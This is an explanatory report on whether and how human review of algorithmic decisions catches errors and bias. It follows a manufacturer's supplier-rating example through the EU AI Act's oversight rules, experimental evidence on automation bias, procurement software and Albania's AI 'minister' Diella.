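More review is not always better, because reviewers' time costs money and they make mistakes of their own. For a given type of case, review pays when

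p·q·H − (1−p)·f·L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, q is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong output, and H is the harm avoided by the correction. In the same way, f is the chance that she spoils a right output, L is the resulting loss, and c is the cost of reviewing one case. The first term is the expected benefit of a review and the second is the expected damage. To correct an error, the reviewer must be able to act on it as well as notice it. Gaube and colleagues say that error detection also depends on whether the available interventions work. If a buyer spots a false rating but cannot change it, q is zero.

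Suppose the software makes 10,000 decisions and 300 are wrong. Reviewers correct 60% of the wrong decisions they see and wrongly change 1% of the right ones. If they review everything, they correct 180 errors and miss 120, but they also wrongly change 97 of the 9,700 right decisions, which leaves 217 errors. If they review only 1,000 flagged cases, which contain 180 of the errors, they correct 108, miss 72 and wrongly change about 8 right decisions. Including the 120 unflagged errors, about 200 errors remain.

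Less careful reviewers, who correct 30% of errors and wrongly change 2% of right decisions, do harm if they review everything. They leave 210 of the 300 original errors and add 194, for a total of 404.

| Arrangement | Errors left by careful reviewers | Errors left by less careful reviewers | Time at 12 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 300 | 300 | None |
| Review of the 1,000 flagged cases | About 200 | About 262 | 200 hours |
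| Review of all 10,000 cases | 217 | 404 | 2,000 hours |

Even careful reviewers leave more errors when they also read the unflagged cases, because they spoil more of those decisions than they correct. The 9,000 unflagged cases contain 120 errors, so p is only 1.3%. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm and review costs nothing, review helps only when p is greater than f/(f+q), which is 1.6% for the careful reviewers and 6.25% for the others.

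The two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm. Suppose each wrong output ends a good supplier's contract, which costs the supplier and its workers 400,000 euros, while wrongly keeping a bad supplier costs the manufacturer 20,000 euros in defective castings. Reviewing an unflagged case is then worth about 3,000 euros on average, far more than twelve minutes of a buyer's time. But if the manufacturer counts only its own losses, and replacing a good foundry costs it 5,000 euros, it loses about 157 euros on average by doing the same review. A company can follow the formula correctly and still review too little, because most of the harm falls on others. This is one reason to set review requirements by law or contract.

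q and f are also fixed in the formula, but a buyer who reads 10,000 cases will probably be less careful with each than one who reads 1,000. All the rates in the example are invented, and a company would have to measure its own.

### What the AI Act demands

For high-risk systems, the AI Act divides the job of preparing a reviewer between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 is mainly about the provider, which has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

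- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop

These rules don't cover the foundry's rating. But if the manufacturer uses a high-risk tool to choose freelance pattern makers after December 2027, the provider might have to warn the purchasing officer that the tool has little data on people who have just started trading. The provider would also have to give her a way to reject a score and to halt the tool if the scores stop making sense.

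On automation bias, the article only requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system, and an officer who is aware of it can still accept a wrong score. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control, but the article has no such rule for choosing freelancers.

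Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Commission's *Article 26* page shows that the deployer may organise this work as it likes, within the provider's instructions. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and suspend its use if there is reason to think it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says that companies point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart shows whom the officer reports to, but not whether she knows how the ratings work or has the authority to refuse one.

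It may be hard to prove that oversight failed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that overseers must protect fundamental rights as well as check accuracy, and that people may disagree about the right answer. In hiring, for example, it is unclear whether the deployer's overseer is bound by the provider's idea of fairness. Without an agreed right answer, it is hard to show that a system unduly influenced anyone. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

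### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Sterz and colleagues offer a more general test than the AI Act. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Each is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The manufacturer's purchasing officer, who has to approve every notice ending a contract, could fall short on any of them.

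Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The officer has it if the foundry keeps its contract when she rejects the notice. She doesn't have it if the ordering software has already moved the work to another foundry, or if her manager restores every recommendation she rejects. Sterz and colleagues call such choices pseudo-options, because they only seem to change something. Poland's employment offices came close to giving advisers pseudo-options between 2014 and 2019, when an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared scrutiny from above.

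Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see what is wrong and what to do about it. The officer needs to know which deliveries lowered the foundry's rating, what the contract requires and what will happen if she rejects the notice. She also needs a way to learn about the flooded road, which probably means phoning the foundry. Explanations of how the software reached its result can help, but the EDPS cautions that they tend to clarify routine cases and may not reveal that a case is one the system cannot handle. For example, an explanation could accurately list six late deliveries without mentioning the flood.

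Self-control means that the officer can choose any available course of action and carry it through. Illness, lack of sleep, or a job dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander can take it away. If she gets 400 notices on a Friday afternoon, she may have the power and knowledge to save the foundry but lack the concentration. Acting quickly does not by itself show a lack of self-control, because Sterz and colleagues count someone who hits the stop button by reflex as having decided.

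To have fitting intentions for her role, the officer must want to reduce the risk from the software while giving proper weight to the interests of everyone involved. If her bonus depends on cutting the number of suppliers, she has a reason to let the foundry's notice through. Even without a bonus, she is under pressure to get through the monthly list.

Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of the definition because it matters only by making the other conditions more likely to be met. They also observe that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the result. So a company cannot fairly blame the officer for a bad notice she had no power to stop. The EDPS likewise warns against scapegoating operators and recommends investigating the whole arrangement after a failure.

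Article 26(2) fits three of these conditions reasonably well. The authority it requires corresponds to causal power, competence and training improve epistemic access, and support could include the time and rest that self-control needs. Neither article explicitly mentions the reviewer's intentions, so a deployer could appoint a trained officer with full authority, pay her by the number of notices she clears, and still argue that it had complied.

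### Practical measures

The EDPS says operators need stable jobs, enough time and confidence that nobody will punish them for overruling the system. The time should fit the task, since it takes longer to judge whether a photograph shows a traffic offence than to check that it shows someone driving. Training should include examples of the system's failures. The EDPS also advises designing the screen carefully, because even a choice of colour can encourage operators to accept the system's output too quickly.

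The officer could also record her own view before she sees the software's. Sterz and colleagues explain that a score acts as an anchor, making people notice the evidence that agrees with it. If she reads the foundry's file first and writes "keep", the rating of 38 becomes a reason to look again. This takes longer, and people tend to like systems less when they have to think first. It helps only if the file contains more than the software's own data.

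The EDPS suggests having a second person check important decisions, either after the first or in parallel without knowing the first person's answer. Parallel review is more independent, but its value depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose the careful reviewers from the earlier example make unrelated mistakes. If two of them read all 10,000 cases and either can overturn a decision, they leave about 241 errors, more than one reviewer alone, because they wrongly overturn nearly twice as many correct decisions. If both must agree to overturn it, they leave about 193. Among the 1,000 flagged cases, where errors are common, letting either reviewer overturn a decision works better, leaving about 165 errors in total, against 235 if both must agree. Real reviewers who share an office and a boss will often make the same mistakes, so the gains are likely to be smaller.

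AESIA's guide concentrates on procedures. It recommends a governance group that includes managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors, and training that ends with an assessment. The system should record both the action it proposed and the action the person took. In one example, software proposes how much aid a family should get. A public official then reviews each application individually and validates the amount using the family's economic and social circumstances. The guide requires this review because the decision matters greatly to the family and is not urgent.

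AESIA and the EDPS differ on planting errors in a reviewer's work. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the software deliberately produces some wrong outputs to see whether people catch them, but only in a test environment, because in live use it could cause a real error. The EDPS gives the example of airport security, where software inserts fictional threats into the X-ray images that screeners are checking and tells the screeners immediately whether they spotted each one. Live tests are better at measuring everyday attention, since people who know they are being tested try harder. AESIA's worry is serious if a planted notice could reach a real supplier. The manufacturer could avoid this by addressing the notice to an invented supplier and making sure the software cannot send it.

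The EDPS adds safeguards against failings in the reviewers. Some come from the legal scholar Johann Laux, who argues that institutions should expect overseers to be biased or self-interested. He says institutions should limit overseers' terms, have several people decide together and publish test results. Affected people should also have an easy way to report errors. The manufacturer would probably have learned about the flooded road from suppliers' complaints before any audit found it.

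### Detecting empty review

Review is empty when a person signs off on outputs without real scrutiny. Auditors often look first at the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this figure may reflect trust in the tool but raises doubts about whether the officers used their own judgement. A low override rate is inconclusive, because reviewers should seldom overrule accurate software. A rate that stays the same after the software starts making more mistakes is a stronger sign of empty review.

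Low override rates can have causes other than inattention. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report whenever they overrule a system may stop overruling it if they fear they cannot justify the decision. Requiring a short reason for approvals as well as rejections would reduce that pressure.

A high override rate is weak evidence by itself that a reviewer is catching errors. Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed jobs sometimes overrule a system just to feel needed. Even a sincere reviewer may reject many outputs because she distrusts them all, without being any better at telling which are wrong. The table compares three reviewers of the same 10,000 decisions, assuming that rejecting a wrong output corrects it.

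| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60% | 1% | 2.8% | 217 |
| Suspicious | 90% | 10% | 12.4% | 1,000 |
| Rejects at random | 12.4% | 12.4% | 12.4% | About 1,466 |

The suspicious reviewer and the random one have the same override rate, although the suspicious one reads the files and the random one in effect decides by chance. Signal detection theory separates two things that affect this rate, sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a reviewer distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before rejecting an output. d′ is calculated by converting the rejection rates for wrong and right outputs into standard deviations on a normal curve, then subtracting the second from the first. The cautious reviewer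 scores 2.58, the suspicious one 2.56 and the random one 0. The cautious and suspicious reviewers are almost equally good at spotting errors and differ mainly in how readily they reject.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a separate paper in which language models act as the overseers, applies this distinction to planted errors. An overseer's accuracy can change because it has become better at distinguishing flawed work or only because it has become more suspicious, and these call for different remedies. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar criticism of research on human users, which often measures accuracy and agreement with the AI and so can miss a change in the evidence people require. At the manufacturer, training might help an officer who cannot recognise a bad rating, while one who recognises bad ratings but rarely rejects them may need clearer permission from her manager.

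Review times are easier to collect. If reading a supplier's file takes about twelve minutes and the log shows approvals every twenty seconds, nobody is reading the files. Long times are weaker evidence of careful review, because the officer may have left the file open while doing something else. It also helps to know whether she opened the contract or phoned the supplier, and whether she spends longer on difficult cases than on easy ones. Article 26 requires deployers to keep only the logs that the system generates automatically, so a company that wants these details recorded should ask for this when it buys the software.

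Planting errors is the most direct way to test how well an officer catches them, because the company knows the right answers in advance. If she catches 30 out of 50, she probably catches between about 46% and 74% of errors of that kind. The test also needs cases the company knows are sound, or an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Measuring how often she wrongly overturns correct decisions takes many more cases, since at a rate of 1% she would overturn only two out of 200.

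These tests work well for factual mistakes, such as a misread customs code, but less well where people disagree about the right answer, for example whether a long relationship with a supplier should outweigh a bad year. They also cover only the errors someone thought to plant. A manufacturer that had never considered floods would not test for them, so it should build some test cases from complaints it has upheld.

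## What experiments show about human review

The manufacturer's example used invented figures for how often reviewers correct wrong outputs and wrongly change correct ones. Experiments have measured these rates, though mostly for decisions about criminal defendants, job applicants or medical images rather than suppliers. Whether reviewers catch errors is a separate question from whether they make decisions fairer or whether the people affected find reviewed decisions more acceptable, though people often treat the three as one. For example, a purchasing officer could catch most false ratings and still favour suppliers from her own country.

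### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and the two together did a task. To compare results as different as error rates and quality scores, the paper used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

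People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23). If results are normally distributed, the combination would still beat the better of the two about 44% of the time. The same experiments can therefore be used both to promote the software and to argue against having a human reviewer.

The results differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better party (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did slightly better (g = 0.19), but with only 34 results this gain could be due to chance. Approving or rejecting a notice that ends a contract is a choice between options, and drafting the letter to the foundry is a creative task.

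Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study, which used the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time in both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

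If the mistakes of people and AI were unrelated, someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have scored about 88% on the hotel reviews and 95% on the birds. People came close to that limit with the birds but fell far short with the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on the AI, which would explain the difference.

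These averages are a rough guide to review. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results provide little evidence about supervisors who watch a system and occasionally stop it. Results also varied widely between experiments. Most performance measures treat all errors alike, so a reviewer who lowers average accuracy but prevents the worst mistakes could still be worth having.

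Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the exercise in *AutoAnalysis* for systems that generate text, images or code, using an almost entirely new set of papers.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| People with AI, against people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |
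| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The pattern has therefore continued despite a change in technology. The new figures need some caution, because AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models were probably outdated by the time the analysis appeared.

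### Catching errors

A reviewer matters most when the software is wrong, but an average over all cases can hide how well reviewers do in those cases. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*, in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

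The radiologists might have followed a colleague's wrong suggestion just as readily. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, tested this in the Netherlands in experiments published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The 605 people in the first study were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The researchers got the same result with another 904 people and then with 1,345 civil servants.

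These participants deferred to a person as readily as to a computer, so they showed no automation bias in the strict sense. But the foundry loses its contract whether the officer defers to computers in particular or to advice in general.

A more recent experiment partly contradicts this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares how often cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and members of the general public changed their answers after advice from an AI or a human analyst. Both groups changed their answers least often when the advice came from a human analyst with low confidence, which the paper presents as a general bias towards automation. The cadets changed their answers less often than the public in every condition. Their training may explain this, but the experiment did not test that. Changing fewer answers is also an improvement only if the advice is wrong.

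In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Harvard computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to predict from short profiles whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. Some participants also saw a prediction from an algorithm similar to those American courts use before trial. These participants still predicted less accurately than the algorithm did alone, and could not tell how accurate the algorithm or their own predictions were.

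Their second paper, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), added decisions about loans and tested several ways of presenting the score. Some of these presentations improved people's predictions. The skill a reviewer needs most is to rely on the score more when it is more accurate, and participants did not do this under any of the presentations. The algorithms were simple statistical models and the participants were not judges, so the results are weak evidence about experts using current AI.

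Better predictions can also lead to worse decisions. In a third experiment, published in 2021, Green and Chen had 2,140 members of the public simulate decisions about pretrial release and government loans. Seeing a risk score made people weigh risk more heavily. In the loans setting, this reduced the aid they gave by 8.3% and offset the benefit of more accurate predictions. A purchasing officer who sees a score for insolvency risk might likewise become too cautious about small foundries, even if every score is correct.

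### Reducing unfairness

A reviewer can reduce unfairness only if she rejects biased advice more readily than fair advice. Selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice mainly when it fits what one already believes, can make this less likely. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for it in their second study by varying the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

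The 1,345 civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers surveyed them soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. If so, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal.

Dutch police officers behaved more like the second group. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed advice that matched their professional intuition. This helps when the system is wrong and the officer's intuition is right, but it also means a fair system will do little to correct a prejudiced officer.

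The largest test with professionals comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes work that began in February 2023 with 528 people in Italy and Germany who acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for a job, and decided how much of a borrowed sum to return as a stand-in for a loan. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models left gender and nationality out.

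That summer 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned them to decide alone, with a fair AI or with a generic one, and paid them according to how a chosen applicant had performed. They told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

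The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, which strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans, they discriminated against women and Italians. The advice influenced them even though they had a warning and full authority to reject it.

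EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias but omits that this bias was against men. Readers could easily conclude that the fair AI helped women.

The professionals also often went against the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice. The AI's bias still had some influence on the professionals' choices.

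The paper concludes that participants overrode the fair AI to favour the candidates they preferred, but its figures support a weaker version of this claim. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices by about the same amount whether they had a fair AI, a generic AI or no AI. The fair AI left people's prejudices roughly unchanged, although some researchers had feared it would amplify them.

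In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override an AI.

An American hiring experiment found much stronger deference. Researchers at the University of Washington asked people to choose three of five candidates to interview, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Four of the candidates were qualified and equally good on paper. Names and affiliations signalled race. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control the amount of bias, which they based on 2024 tests of three real systems. Their paper, *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), reports that the 528 participants chose candidates of all groups at equal rates without AI or with neutral AI. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time.

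The two designs may explain much of the difference. In the American experiment the qualified candidates were equally good, so participants had little reason to reject the advice. The European applicants differed in education, income and interview score, and the professionals had just written down which characteristics they cared about. A purchasing officer choosing between two similar foundries faces a choice more like the one in the American experiment, so small biases in the ratings could decide most of her choices.

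### Acceptance by the people affected

Researchers have tested how human review affects decisions much more than how it affects the people subject to them. Gaudeul and colleagues paid real applicants according to the professionals' choices, but their findings are about those choices, not about whether the applicants thought them legitimate.

The closest evidence compares human decisions with automated ones. *Computer Says No* (2021), a review of research on decision support in organisations, discusses a 2018 experiment by Lee in which people judged algorithmic and human decisions equally fair when the task seemed mechanical, such as scheduling shifts. For hiring and evaluating employees, they considered the algorithm less fair and less trustworthy, partly because they thought it lacked intuition. By analogy, the foundry might accept an automated calculation of late deliveries more readily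 than an automated decision to end a twenty-year relationship.

Lee's participants read about managers and algorithms that made decisions separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether people are more willing to accept an algorithm's decision when a person reviews it. The participants were also imagining the decision and had lost nothing. A supplier that has lost 60% of its revenue may care more about getting the contract back than about who took it away. If a reviewer makes people more willing to accept decisions but corrects no errors, the company benefits and the supplier is arguably worse off, because it is less likely to complain.

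### Judging first and slowing down

Several experiments bear on the suggestion that the officer record her own view before she sees the rating. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) builds on an arrangement of this kind. Participants predicted the risk for 50 criminal defendants, and in one version they saw the algorithm's prediction after each of their own and could revise their answer. The researchers paid them according to the score

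1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. Someone who predicts a 30% risk scores 0.91 if the defendant complies and 0.51 if he doesn't, so participants do best on average by stating what they really believe.

The paper's main idea is to show the algorithm's prediction only when it is likely to improve on the person's first answer. This produced better predictions than always showing it. The method needs data on how people respond and how cases turned out, which a court may eventually collect. It would be harder for a manufacturer to use, because a manufacturer that ends a contract never learns how the supplier would have performed.

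Zana Buçinca and colleagues, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested designs that make people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by having them answer first or wait for the suggestion. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than simply showing explanations did, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited most. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an employer who chose an interface by staff preference would tend to pick a less effective one.

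Slower interfaces can also have side effects. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), people had to click a button before they could see a language model's answer on some topics, and the button came with a reminder of how their own expertise compared with the model's. They consulted the model less on those topics, and their accuracy there barely changed. But their behaviour also changed on topics without the button. If the manufacturer slows down approvals for long-standing suppliers, its officer may start to treat new suppliers differently too.

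### Explanations, training and accountability

The evidence on explanations is mixed. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that gave an explanation. The two findings are compatible, because generative systems can explain themselves in ordinary language and older ones mostly could not. But the gain may also come from other differences between the experiments with explanations and those without, and the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory.

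Neither of two studies shows that explanations help people reject bad advice. In one, explanations had no effect on Dutch police officers' trust in a system's recommendations. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, reports the other, in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice.

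Reviewers are unlikely to learn much from practice without prompt feedback. The professionals in the European experiment complained that they never learned how well they or the AI had done. The EU Policy Lab recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases, which seems sensible, although the experiment did not test it.

Some evidence supports giving reviewers specific warnings. In one experiment on preselecting job applicants, participants who were told that the system could make errors checked its output more thoroughly, while those told that they were responsible for the decision did not. Participants who checked more thoroughly also tended to choose better applicants. In the European experiment, however, the warning about discrimination didn't make people any less likely to follow the generic AI. A possible reason is that an officer can check an error against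 a file but cannot see bias in a single comparison of two applicants.

In the American hiring experiment, some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect groups with ideas such as high status. These participants were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the usual stereotypes. They took the test immediately before the task, so it is unclear whether an annual training day would have any such effect.

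Accountability appears to work better when people expect to have to justify their decisions to someone. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) summarises earlier findings that social accountability reduces automation bias, and that time pressure and complex tasks may increase overreliance. *Computer Says No* likewise finds that people who feel accountable examine decisions more thoroughly and use more information. This fits the failure of the message about responsibility, since telling an officer that she is responsible has no consequences for her if nobody will ask about the foundry.

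Dividing the task between people and AI may be more promising than any change to the screen. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis did this, too few to establish a gain. The 2026 analysis found that combinations with some division of labour did better, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. At the manufacturer, the software could count late deliveries while the officer phones suppliers to find out why they were late. She would then contribute knowledge the software lacks instead of repeating its calculation.

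### From the laboratory to the office

Laboratory participants usually work for a short time and have little at stake. Those who predicted risk for 50 defendants finished in about twenty minutes and earned an average bonus of $2.31. They did not get tired over months of approvals or have a manager who disliked overrides. But they also didn't know the people involved, and nobody would sue them for a mistake. These differences could make real reviewers worse or better than laboratory participants, so companies should not use laboratory error rates in their calculations without adjustment.

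In the 2026 analysis, workers hired through online marketplaces tended to benefit less from AI than other participants. Studies that rely on these workers may therefore underestimate what trained staff can do, although experts can also struggle with AI, as the radiologists did.

Experiments in real institutions are rare. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analyses preliminary data from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received a risk score for some arrested people and not for others. The score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. This is very different from the radiologists' deference, but it doesn't prove that the judge was good at spotting bad scores, because scores that mostly match what a judge would have decided anyway also change little.

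Even field trials can mislead. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models how a trial's design can alter the behaviour it is supposed to measure. A judge who has just seen several scores may decide the next case differently even if no score appears, perhaps to be consistent. The cases without scores are then no longer a reliable comparison.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a statistical risk model introduced in 2016. A technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Because the fault was accidental, the researchers had less control than in an experiment, but the staff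 were professionals making real decisions about children.

Those staff had also spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records. In the European experiment, the researchers deliberately showed the professionals only the characteristics that the AI had used. This design isolates the AI's influence better, but it removes one of the main reasons for having a reviewer.

None of these experiments tested a purchasing officer who could phone the supplier before deciding. Research on the newest systems does not fill this gap either. Chatrath and colleagues, for example, modelled the clinicians' review in their audits instead of testing it.

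## Choosing, rating and dropping suppliers

Software now makes decisions about suppliers from the first search to the end of the contract, and an early mistake can remove a firm before anyone looks at it. If the pump manufacturer wants a new source of bronze castings, its software might start with 300 foundries. The purchasing officer can phone a foundry before she decides about it, but only if the software has shown her that foundry.

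| Stage | What the software takes in | What it produces | Where a person can change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The specification, supplier databases, websites, past orders | A shortlist of eight | When choosing the search terms, or by checking firms left off the list |
| Exclusion checks | Company registers, court records, lists of sanctioned or barred firms | A pass or a possible match | When comparing the match with the firm's own records |
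| Bid scoring | The bids, the award criteria and their weights | Points and a ranking | When setting the weights, or before the award |
| Labour and environmental risk rating | Questionnaires, audits, certificates, news reports | A rating or an alert | When investigating the alert |
| Price negotiation | Current terms, market prices, the buyer's limits | Offers and sometimes an agreement | When setting the limits, or after talks stall |
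| Suspension | Deliveries, defects, ratings | A block, or a recommendation to end the contract | Before it takes effect, or after a complaint |

### Firms that never reach a reviewer

Much of this software works before there is a bid to review. OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* cites a study of the AI functions that public procurement platforms offer, which found that 54% of the functions supported planning and the pre-tender stage, and 31% supported the tender itself. In *Leveraging AI for sustainable public procurement*, Andhov, Darnall and Andhov report that public bodies still make little use of such tools and that most research on the tools concerns private companies.

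Suppose the family foundry's website advertises "gunmetal", which is a kind of bronze, and the search misses it. The foundry gets no letter, because nobody has rejected it. The officer may review the eight shortlisted firms carefully, and her override rate may look reasonable, but neither helps a firm the search missed. If the search includes the best foundry 80% of the time, she can choose it at most 80% of the time, however good her judgement is.

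She can check for this by reviewing a random sample of the rejected firms. If 15 of the 292 rejected foundries were suitable, a sample of 20 would have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of them. The review would take an afternoon, and finding a single suitable foundry could be enough to reveal the problem with "gunmetal".

Public buyers have less of this problem when they advertise a contract openly, because the foundry can bid without being found first. The problem returns when a public buyer invites bids only from a list that software drew up.

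Exclusion checks can also remove a firm without its knowledge. If the foundry shares its name with a company convicted of bribery, the software may report a match. An officer could correct this in minutes by comparing registration numbers, but if the software drops the foundry automatically, its owner will only notice that invitations have stopped. Some real matches also need judgement. Under EU procurement law, a firm with a conviction can usually try to show that it has put things right, for example by paying compensation and replacing the managers responsible, and the authority has to weigh that evidence.

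Other tools look for signs of corruption or collusion in the bids. The OECD describes a Hungarian study of 119,000 government tenders in which adding the text of the tender documents raised a model's accuracy from 77% to 82%. The model still misclassifies almost one tender in five, so its output can justify an investigation but is a poor reason to exclude anybody.

At the scoring stage, the most important human choice may be how much weight to give price and quality, which is decided before the bids arrive. Suppose the foundry offers castings for 100,000 euros and scores 90 out of 100 for quality, while a rival asks 90,000 euros and scores 70. The cheapest bid gets full marks for price and the others get proportionally fewer. If price counts for 60% and quality for 40%, the foundry wins by 90 points to 88. If price counts for 70% and quality for 30%, the rival wins by 91 to 90. The weights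 therefore largely determine the winner, and an officer who checked only the software's arithmetic would find nothing wrong in either case.

Software can also score a bid's quality, for instance by comparing it with past winners. The OECD warns that skewed training data could lead the software to favour certain bidders, and that the harm would spread faster than if an official decided one bid at a time.

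### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. He said that it would manage and award all public tenders, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. He also presented it as immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

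Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president's decree did not list Diella in the cabinet. The decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running Diella. The government played a speech by the avatar in parliament that month, and the script described Diella as "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025).

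Diella is known to work as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal, where it answers simple questions and helps people obtain official documents. A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that it had a real role in decisions, and the government had not explained what data it used or who supervised it. In February 2026 Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, said there was still no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*).

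A lack of public evidence doesn't prove that Diella played no part in tenders, since the government could have used it without saying so. But Rama's later statements also suggest that it played no part. The government presented a new model of centralised procurement on 17 November 2026 (Kalemi, 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's own account from the Media and Information Agency, reports that Rama announced that work on the new electronic system was about to start and that humans would still make the decisions.

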